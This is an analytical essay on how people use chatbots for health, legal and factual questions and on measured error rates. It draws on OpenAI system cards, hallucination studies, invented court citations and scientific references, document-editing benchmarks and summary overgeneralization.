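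Private use also brings more serious questions. About 35% of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. At weekends, people asked less often for business letters, marketing copy and slide decks, and more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Tax questions peaked just before the American filing deadline and fell sharply after it. On 14 April 2026 they were eight times as common as on an average day in May. People evidently ask about tax when their return is nearly due, which leaves them little time to check the answer.

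### Health, taxes and the law

The best source of independent figures is Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI*, from October 2026. The researchers recruited a panel of Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations, and analysed 3.4 million of them from 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model read the person's side of each conversation and picked its main subject from a list of 28.

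Health and medicine was the most common topic, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images. In a second analysis, the researchers used a classifier to check every conversation for health content and found it in 22%.

The two figures measure different things. In the first, 10.2%, each conversation has only one main subject, so a conversation about planning a holiday that includes a question about drinking on antibiotics presumably counts as travel. The second, 22%, also includes emotional support, which makes up 20% of the conversations it covers. Without emotional support, it falls to about 17.6%. Even if the 10.2% included no emotional support, this explains only about 4 of the 12 points between the figures. The remaining 7 or so must come from conversations in which health was a side issue, or from a broader definition of health.

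The 10% figure is the more natural measure of how much of ChatGPT's use is about health, but 22% is closer to how often a false statement about health could reach someone, because a wrong answer about antibiotics does the same harm whatever the conversation was mainly about. Both figures include questions that aren't dangerous. About a quarter of the health conversations in the 22% count asked about a symptom or a condition, or 5% to 6% of all conversations.

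OpenAI's own estimate is lower. According to a company report quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide relate to healthcare. In the 2025 study, health, fitness, beauty and self-care advice came to about 6%. Some of the difference must come from the populations, since Rutgers covered only Americans and many of OpenAI's users live elsewhere. Some of it comes from the labels, because the 2025 study sorted messages by the kind of help the user wanted, not by subject. Its instructions put a question about recent breakthroughs in cancer research under specific information, and a letter to a health insurer would count as Writing.

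Health is the subject where people are least likely to use chatbots as drafting tools. In the Rutgers data, users asked a question in 80% of the conversations that were mainly about health, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%. A large volume of health conversations would be no great cause for concern if people mostly used ChatGPT to word a letter to their insurer or tidy up notes for an appointment.

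Politics, government and law came up in another 7.8% of conversations. Of those, 53%, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, official papers or legal situation. Together with the conversations mainly about health, these personal ones make up as much as one in seven of all conversations, or slightly less if some fall into both groups.

Shares of conversations also don't show how many people are involved. A tenth of the panel's conversations were mainly about health, but 49% of the panel had at least one conversation during the year with health as the main or a secondary subject. For politics, government and law, the figure was 47%. Worldwide, about 200 million people, or one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, sent a message about healthcare each week, according to OpenAI numbers reported by Becker's Hospital Review.

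The people who use chatbots to edit emails are to a large extent the same people who ask them for medical advice, so it is hard to divide users into a careful majority and a reckless minority.

The Rutgers panel is probably not typical of ChatGPT users, because its members agreed to give a university a year of their conversations. People with the most sensitive problems may have been the least willing to join, in which case the true share of health and legal questions would be even higher. But the panel may also have attracted people who use ChatGPT for everything. The researchers used a language model to label the conversations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, so all three may share some labeling mistakes.

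### Whether people take factual questions elsewhere

The defence also depends on users sorting their tasks and taking important factual questions to more reliable sources. If many people did this, and got better at it with experience, one would expect factual questions to make up a shrinking share of what they send to chatbots. Their share grew between 2024 and 2025.

Survey data also show that looking things up is an ordinary use of chatbots among adults under 50. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* found that 54% of Americans under 30 used chatbots to search for information, as did 53% of those aged 30 to 49. The share was 37% among people aged 50 to 64 and 20% among those over 64. Pew counted people rather than messages and relied on what they remembered and were willing to say, so its figures are a useful check on the logs.

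OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence against sorting than it seems, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had *ever* tried, out of 53, and that count can only go up. A user who asked one legal question, got a bad answer and never asked another would still have that kind of task included in their count.

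Another possible explanation, which favours the defence, is that people began to bring ChatGPT their factual questions because it had become good enough to answer them. They would still be choosing tasks by what it does well, but those tasks would have grown to include factual questions. ChatGPT can now search the web, and Chatterji and colleagues describe the Seeking Information category as a very close substitute for a search engine. They think use increased among long-standing users partly because the models improved and partly because people slowly discovered what the models were good for.

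Users seem happy with the answers. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge each user's satisfaction from their next message, and asking got better ratings than doing. But this was the least reliable of their labels, with a kappa of only 0.14 against human judgment. Users who believe a wrong answer can also sound just as satisfied as those who got a right one. To judge whether people had good reason to move their questions to chatbots, one would need to know how often the answers were correct.

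The logs also leave out the questions people took to a pharmacist instead of a chatbot, and what people did after reading a reply. In the Rutgers data, health's share of conversations peaks at about one in eight, around 5 and 6 in the morning. The logs don't record which of those people rang a doctor when the surgery opened and which relied on what ChatGPT told them.

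## Error rates measured on ordinary chatbot conversations

ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions are wrong much less often than recall tests suggest. In OpenAI's tests, published in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model that handled most ChatGPT questions in August 2025 got 47% of the questions wrong on SimpleQA, a recall test. When it replied to prompts like those people send to ChatGPT, about 12% of its replies contained a major factual error, which is lower but still a lot.

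### How OpenAI checks the replies

OpenAI starts with prompts that it describes as representative of the messages people send to ChatGPT. The model being tested replies to each prompt with web browsing available, as it is by default in ChatGPT. Another language model then picks out the factual claims in the reply and checks them on the web for major and minor errors.

This produces a claim-level rate, the percentage of factual claims that contain an error of either kind, and a response-level rate, the percentage of replies that contain at least one major error.

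The card's description of the test doesn't give the number of prompts or define "major". It also doesn't specify whether the prompts include requests for poems or reworded emails, which may produce no factual claims. If OpenAI left such requests out, the error rates across all ChatGPT use would be lower than the published ones.

To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

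The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret. If the grader and a human each marked 10% of claims as wrong, they would disagree on at most 20%, even if they never picked the same claim. Disagreement on 25% suggests that the sample contained more doubtful claims than ordinary replies do. If so, agreement on ordinary claims would be higher. The people also judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors were in claims it missed. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because the prompts come from private conversations.

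### Four models on two tests

The table sets OpenAI's results on ordinary prompts beside the same models' SimpleQA error rates.

| | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions answered wrongly, without web access | 52% | 46% | 47% | 40% |
| Wrong claims on ordinary prompts, with browsing | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Replies to ordinary prompts with a major wrong claim | 20.6% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 4.8% |

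GPT-4o and o3 are the older models. In the GPT-5 system, gpt-5-main was the fast model that answered most questions, while gpt-5-thinking reasoned at length before replying. A program called a router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the request, and smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. The 4.8% in the last column is therefore not the error rate a typical user experienced. If gpt-5-main had answered all of the 2.6 billion messages that people sent each day in June 2025, about 300 million replies a day would have contained a major error.

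Each SimpleQA answer makes only one claim, so its error rate can be compared with either of the other two rows. SimpleQA's error rates are 3.6 to 8.9 times as high as the claim-level rates and 2.1 to 8.3 times as high as the response-level rates. The response-level comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants to know how often a question will get a bad answer.

SimpleQA isn't a reliable guide to which model makes fewer major errors in ordinary conversations, either. o3 made fewer errors on it than GPT-4o, but a slightly larger share of o3's replies to ordinary prompts contained a major error. The SimpleQA error rate of gpt-5-thinking was only six points below o3's, yet less than 5% of its replies to ordinary prompts contained a major error, compared with 22% of o3's.

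### Easier questions, web search and freer answers

The two tests differ in the difficulty of their questions and in whether the model can search the web. The card doesn't report results for SimpleQA with search or ordinary prompts without it, both of which would be needed to separate these effects. For gpt-5-main, the SimpleQA error rate was 4.9 times the claim-level rate on ordinary prompts. If we assume that turning search off would double the errors on ordinary prompts, to about 19% of claims, the questions and the form of the answers would account for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

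OpenAI did test the effect of search on other prompts, taken from two benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed accounts of concepts or of particular people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The researchers ran each model with browsing on and off. They used o3 to list the claims in every reply, check them online in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both conditions, so its advantage did not depend on search.

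The difference on longer answers also had little to do with how many facts each model had learned. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and o3 answered 54%. A likely explanation is that gpt-5-thinking was better at leaving out details it would probably get wrong. A model can write a good biography without including a birth date, but when a SimpleQA question is about the date itself, the model has to give it, guess or decline.

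Most ordinary requests let a model choose some of the facts it includes, which would lower its error rate even if it knew no more. It has no such choice when a user needs one particular fact, such as the deadline for an appeal. Asking that kind of question without web search is more like SimpleQA than the average error rate for ordinary prompts would suggest.

### From wrong claims to wrong replies

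Most replies contain several claims, so a small claim-level rate could in principle affect a large share of replies. OpenAI also reports the average number of correct claims in a reply, which was 5.9 for gpt-5-main. If those were 90.4% of the total, a reply contained about 6.5 claims, of which 0.6 were wrong. If each claim had the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the others, the share of replies with at least one error would be

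1 − (1 − 0.096)^6.5 ≈ 48%

The measured share of replies with a major error was 11.6%. The same calculation gives a similar gap for the other models:

| | Claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply | Replies with any error, if errors were independent | Replies with a major error, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 1.0 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 0.6 | 48% | 11.6% |
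| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 0.3 | 29% | 4.8% |

Part of the gap must come from errors clustering in the same replies. A model that misidentifies a plant will probably also be wrong about how often to water it and whether it is safe for cats, while a reply about a familiar plant may contain no mistakes. Replies also differ in how many factual claims they make. If half of them made none and the other half made 13 each, independent errors would affect about 37% of replies instead of 48%.

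The rest of the difference arises because the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the 11.6% includes only replies with at least one major error. If about one in five of gpt-5-main's wrong claims were major, the two figures would be consistent even if errors didn't cluster in the same replies.

Clustering alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If every error were major, the affected replies would average 5.4 wrong claims each, almost as many as the total number of claims in an average reply. So a good share of the errors were probably minor, and between 12% and 48% of gpt-5-main's replies probably contained at least one error, major or minor.

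That range matters to the dispute about everyday use because the "careless speech" that worries Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consists largely of small inaccuracies, which the response-level rate leaves out. Whether an error is minor can also depend on how the user uses the answer. A date that is off by a week may not matter in a summary of a treaty's history, but it could cost someone money if it is a tax deadline.

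With the newer models, the share of replies with a major error fell more than the share of wrong claims. The drops were 78% and 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and 44% and 26% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. Either the remaining errors were milder, or more of them were in the same few replies.

### Later models

OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2, but the results can't be combined with the earlier ones. According to the news site Aigazine, the company again used prompts resembling real conversations and a grader with web access, and retested the older GPT-5 model for comparison.

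| | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, as reported in August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, as reported with GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first two rows describe the same model, yet the share of claims that were wrong fell by three-quarters while the share of replies with a major error rose by half. The prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims must have changed. For example, the new grader may have split replies into many more claims. If the number of wrong claims per reply with a major error had stayed the same, the grader would have counted about 47 claims per reply, up from seven or eight. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with GPT-5's original 4.5% would suggest that errors fell by more than 80%. On the new test alone, GPT-5.2's error rate was 27% lower than GPT-5's for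 claims and 21% lower for replies.

In the new figures, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a later model isn't always more accurate. All three models are thinking models, so the figures don't cover the faster models that answer most questions.

In 2026 OpenAI moved to harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses three sets to test the fast model that ChatGPT adopted that May:

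- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which OpenAI calls high-stakes.

OpenAI chose these prompts because models were especially likely to hallucinate on them, and it warns that the resulting rates don't show how common errors are in production traffic. The rates are still useful for comparing models. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, released only two months earlier, on the high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on the conversations that users had flagged.

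OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a revised GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly another 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors on high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% fewer on the other two. If the prompts and grader stayed the same between May and August, both models made about a fifth as many wrong claims on high-stakes questions as GPT-5.3 Instant did in March.

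Free users got the smaller of these improvements. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that Luna became their default model, while paying users got Sol. Replies with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to van Weelie. OpenAI's 60% reduction may be smaller because it counts claims rather than replies.

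The tests on user-flagged conversations probably exaggerate progress somewhat, because the set includes only conversations in which an earlier model made a mistake. Some of those mistakes would have been due to chance, so a new model could avoid them without being more accurate overall. SimpleQA's selection rule creates a similar bias.

For the next two flagship models, OpenAI reported only this user-flagged test, which checked whether a reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the original version of GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains when the model had little time to reason.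 The card adds that error rates should be much higher on these conversations than in production.

The July card includes one test based on real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each conversation and used another model to check for several kinds of misconduct, including fabricated facts. OpenAI calls the rate of fabrication very low. But the test looks for misconduct in the model's reasoning, so it would presumably miss a false statement if nothing in that reasoning suggested it was false. OpenAI also acknowledges that the judging model is less precise for fabrication than for other categories, so a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms.

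These later results allow only a rough guess at the current rate for ordinary conversations. If GPT-5.3 Instant was no better than gpt-5-main, and major errors on ordinary prompts have since fallen as much as wrong claims on user-flagged ones, the share of replies with a major error would have dropped from 11.6% to about 5% for the August version of Luna and 3% for the August version of Sol. The true figures would be higher if progress was slower on ordinary prompts than on the harder, user-flagged ones.

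### Real conversations with older models

Ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's, but weak models get many of them wrong too. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, found hallucinations in 163 of 400 real conversations (40.8%). The conversations, from April to August 2023, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats. Each had two user messages and two replies. Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination, even though replies averaged only about 100 words.

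Three people independently labelled the replies in the first 200 conversations, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59). One of them then labelled the other 200 alone.

Ren and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than OpenAI's test does. They include replies that don't fit the request, as when a user asked how to make a drug and the model described the drug instead. They found 85 such replies, and nine in which the model contradicted itself. Another 157, about 20% of all replies, conflicted with known facts. In one of these, the model wrongly said that the energy an object gains when lifted 100 metres differs from the energy an identical object has when it hits the ground after falling from that height.

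The choice of conversations also raised the rate. Ren and colleagues excluded groups of chats that mainly involved stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. This reduced the pool from about 48,000 conversations to 25,600. If none of the excluded conversations contained a hallucination, the rate for the whole pool would be about 22% instead of 40.8%. They also kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, so the sample doesn't cover long discussions or other languages.

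Most importantly, the models were much weaker than today's, so the 40.8% figure is not an estimate of how often current chatbots make mistakes. The 400 conversations came from 25 models, but nearly half used vicuna-13b, a small open model, and only five used GPT-4.

The study is more useful as a test of whether everyday requests rarely lead to errors. Its conversations weren't chosen because a model had failed on them, as OpenAI's SimpleQA questions were, yet about a third of the replies contained errors. The much lower error rates on ordinary prompts in 2025 must therefore be due in large part to better models and web search, not only to easy requests.

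Error rates also varied a lot by topic. They were highest, at 60%, for mathematics and for dates and calendars. The rate was 36% for medical and health questions and 28% for finance, while jokes and several kinds of greeting had no errors. This fits the idea that some uses are much safer than others, but not all writing tasks had rates near zero. The rate was 17% for business emails and similar writing and 40% for grammar correction. These figures are rough because each topic had only about 17 conversations on average.

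Ren and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the hallucinations that people had marked. Gemma-3-27B caught the most of the six models they tried, but it missed 28%, and nearly half of the replies it flagged were fine. Those models were given only the question and answer, whereas OpenAI's grader can look claims up. Even so, the results are a reason to want more detail about a grader than a single agreement figure provides.

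### Task success among Claude users

Anthropic (2026) used a broader measure, which was whether Claude completed the task it was given. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its chatbot in November 2025 and asked Claude to assess them. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of them. In a second sample of a million requests, sent mostly by businesses' software through Anthropic's programming interface, the rate was 49%.

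Harder tasks succeeded less often, though the difference was small in the chatbot. Anthropic estimated difficulty by how much schooling someone would need to understand the user's messages. Chatbot tasks that required less than a high-school education succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 66% for college-level tasks. Conversations about managing everyday life succeeded 78% of the time, and those about software development 61%.

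Task length made more difference, at least in the business requests. Tasks that would take a person under an hour succeeded about 60% of the time, while those of five hours or more succeeded about 45%. A line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The equivalent point for the chatbot would be about 19 hours, though this is an extrapolation. Anthropic suggests that conversation helps because users can break a long job into steps and correct mistakes as they go. The business sample contained only single exchanges, some from the middle of a longer session, so later corrections would not have counted.

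People choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and Anthropic warns that success rates will overstate Claude's abilities if users avoid tasks they expect it to fail. This selection matters less for measuring the risk to users, which depends on the tasks they do bring. But better models won't necessarily raise the success rate, because people may respond by bringing harder tasks.

The 33% of chatbot conversations without a success also cannot be read as an error rate. Claude was assessing transcripts of its own work, and Anthropic had checked those assessments against a human researcher's on only a small set of conversations. Anthropic considers the measure inexact but good enough to show which kinds of task Claude does better or worse on.

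A chatbot can fail at a task without saying anything false, or complete it despite a false statement. If someone asks for a program and the code won't run, the error message makes the failure obvious. But if someone asks when a tax return is due, gets the wrong date and thanks Claude, the transcript may well look like a success.

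## Errors in drafting, editing and brainstorming

Mistakes in drafting, editing and brainstorming are often harmless or easy to see, as when a chatbot rewords a short email. They can be serious and hard to spot when a draft needs facts that the user didn't supply, or when someone relies on a summary or a long edit without rereading the original.

### Drafts that read well

The classic evidence that drafting tolerates mistakes comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), an early experiment that assigned 453 professionals writing tasks from their own lines of work, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders from the same occupations scored their work 18% higher. In an earlier version of the paper, 68% of the ChatGPT users said they had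 submitted its first output without editing it. If drafts from that early model had been full of obvious mistakes, unedited work should have scored badly.

The tasks were short and required little outside knowledge, so there were few facts to get wrong. Graders who don't look anything up also can't mark down a false sentence that sounds right.

Another experiment from the same year measured correctness and quality separately. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem designed to be hard for GPT-4. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't, yet graders rated their written recommendations more highly. Both experiments used models that are long out of date, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.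 The experiments still show why a high mark for writing is weak evidence that the content is correct.

The main danger in a draft is a false fact that the user didn't ask for. If a chatbot adds a degree to someone's cover letter, the applicant will immediately see that it's wrong. But a legal argument needs past cases to support it, and to cite each one the chatbot has to recall which court decided what, and when. The user may not notice a mistake in the middle of a fluent paragraph. Recall benchmarks test this ability, so their scores are more relevant to drafting than the defence assumes.

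### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

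Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in law.

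The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin is still adding older cases to the database. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The November total includes about 1,630 cases dated up to then, assuming the second-quarter cases were evenly spread, so Charlotin must have found roughly 175 of them later. The third-quarter figure will probably rise in the same way, and the fourth quarter was only a little over half finished at the November count.

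The total also leaves out many cases, because Charlotin generally includes one only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that many hallucinations escape notice, that judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with a chatbot, either, so the database can't provide an error rate. A few thousand cases could mean that invented citations are rare or that courts catch few of them.

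Lawyers have to look up a citation to tell whether it is real, because none of them knows every past case, Charlotin told The Straits Times in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The same article describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. A chatbot asked to correct a quotation has to recall the wording if it doesn't have the text of the decision, even though the request is for editing.

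Invented cases are the easiest kind of legal error to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were cases that did not exist, 26% were false descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A search for a case name can expose an invented case in a minute, but someone has to read the decision to catch a false description. Misdescribed cases are therefore probably more common, relative to invented ones, than these figures suggest. Arguments that quietly hurt the client, which Hicks (2026) mentions in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, are even harder to spot because they may cite only real cases and describe them accurately.

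LawDistrict also found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Many of them presumably used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer, who might have noticed a weak argument.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers can estimate how often invented sources end up in finished scientific papers by checking whether the references exist.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers by searching for each title in large academic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022. The researchers counted the increase since then as references invented by chatbots. By August 2025, these made up an estimated 0.27% of references in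 PubMed Central, a medical archive, 0.39% on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences. The researchers estimated that the four collections they studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The low rate of 0.27% is a share of all references, including the great majority that authors presumably found without a chatbot. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. If the true figure was 20% and authors pasted in what they got without checking, chatbots would have had to supply only about 2% of arXiv references for 0.39% of all arXiv references to be fake. The low rate in published papers may therefore reflect how rarely authors used chatbots for references, or how many fakes they removed, rather than how reliable the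 chatbots were.

The 19.9% comes from *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, which examined mental health literature reviews written by GPT-4o. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. This writing task shows the link between rarity and error that Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination predicts. GPT-4o is an old model, but rates still vary widely. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test from the same year in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations.

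A second audit found far fewer invented references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central and described the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives the total as 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51 by the end of 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample from the same archive had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% equals about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times Topaz's figure for the end of 2025.

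Part of the gap comes from what each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the papers in the Lancet audit contained 125.6 million references, but Topaz's team verified only 97.1 million. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the team had left out references without a working identifier, where invented ones are most likely to be. Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount, because it attributes the whole increase in unmatched titles to chatbots, including any part with another cause. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

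Both audits found a steep rise in fake references, and so have smaller studies. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 in the 2025 papers at one computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 papers. Chatbots may not be the only source, since Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. However, 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fake references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked a chatbot's output.

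Invented references are hard to spot because they fit the paper's topic, follow the right format and often name real researchers. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into print and found that 85.3% of the invented references had survived editing and peer review. Even specialists in language models miss them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at the leading language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025.

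It is less clear how much harm invented references do. If an author cites an invented paper for a commonplace remark in the introduction, the findings are unaffected. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether a journal should retract a paper over an invented reference depends on the reference's role in supporting the results. Mohammad Hosseini, a specialist in research ethics at Northwestern University, sees a bigger problem in real references that AI has used inaccurately or selectively. Nobody can yet detect those on a large scale, so researchers have counted the errors that are easiest to find, as they have with court filings.

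### Edits that change the meaning

Even when the user supplies the text, a chatbot can add invented facts. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Topaz began the Lancet audit after an AI tool meant to polish one of his papers silently added a source that didn't exist. According to CBS News, the made-up source passed through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

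A more ordinary risk is that an edit changes what the text means. Suppose a tenant drafts a message to a landlord, "I can probably move out by 31 March if the new flat is ready", and asks a chatbot to make it shorter and more confident. The chatbot replies, "I will move out by 31 March." The date is right and the chatbot has added no new facts, but it has removed "probably" and the condition about the new flat. The landlord may then promise the home to someone else from 1 April.

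A recall benchmark could not detect this mistake, since the task requires no recall. A fact-checking program with web access would not catch it either, because the truth depends on the tenant's plans. The tenant knows those plans and can see the mistake by reading one sentence, but the same change would be much easier to miss in the middle of a ten-page document.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well models edit longer documents. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and film subtitles, and wrote editing tasks that could be reversed. For example, a model might split a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so any difference is an error.

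The researchers wrote a program for each field to compare the documents. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs no points, while changing it to 800 g costs a lot. Each test consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits, with no human correction along the way. These are the results for the three best models:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content preserved after 2 edits | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
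| Content preserved after 20 edits | 80.9% | 73.1% | 71.5% |
| Tests with a severe failure within 2 edits | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Tests with a severe failure within 20 edits | 38.1% | 49.7% | 55.2% |

Severe failures, meaning round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points, account for more than 80% of the total damage for these models. Most edits did little or no harm before one did a lot. Someone who carefully checks the first three edits and finds nothing wrong therefore has only limited reason to trust the fourth.

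The type of damage also affects whether a reader notices it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reader may well notice that half a recipe is missing, but is less likely to spot a wrong quantity.

The study's headline result, that the best models corrupt a quarter of a document, is a poor guide to everyday editing because it applies to 20 complicated edits in a row. Few people ask a chatbot to reorganise the same file 20 times without checking the results. If the errors in the first two edits were evenly divided between them, each edit damaged about 2% to 3% of the content. Models also preserved more of the content in short texts. With documents of about 750 words, GPT-5.4 preserved 97.3% of the content after two edits and 91.4% after 20. With documents ten times as long, it preserved 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after 20. Laban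 and colleagues also found that models had much more difficulty with tasks like splitting and merging files than with local changes to the wording.

After the paper attracted attention, the researchers made a similar point in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They described the benchmark as a stress test and said that commercial products can reduce such errors by adding checks. The models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o preserved only 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, preserved 71.5%. Newer models probably do better still.

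The results therefore support the defence for short edits to a text the user knows well, such as the tenant's email, but give much less support to the idea that all editing is safe. Models did worse on recipes and fiction than on code, and Python code was the only kind of document that most of the 19 models could edit 20 times with almost no loss.

### Summaries that claim too much

Summarising also starts from a text that contains the correct information, but people often ask for a summary because they don't want to read that text. This makes it hard for them to notice what the chatbot left out.

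Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they were based on. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

- a result about a particular group becomes a statement about a whole category of people or things
- the past tense becomes the present, so that what happened in a study sounds like what always happens
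- a finding becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of at least one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each abstract, such conclusions appeared in 65 of the summaries by ChatGPT-4o, 89 by Meta's Llama 3.3 and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

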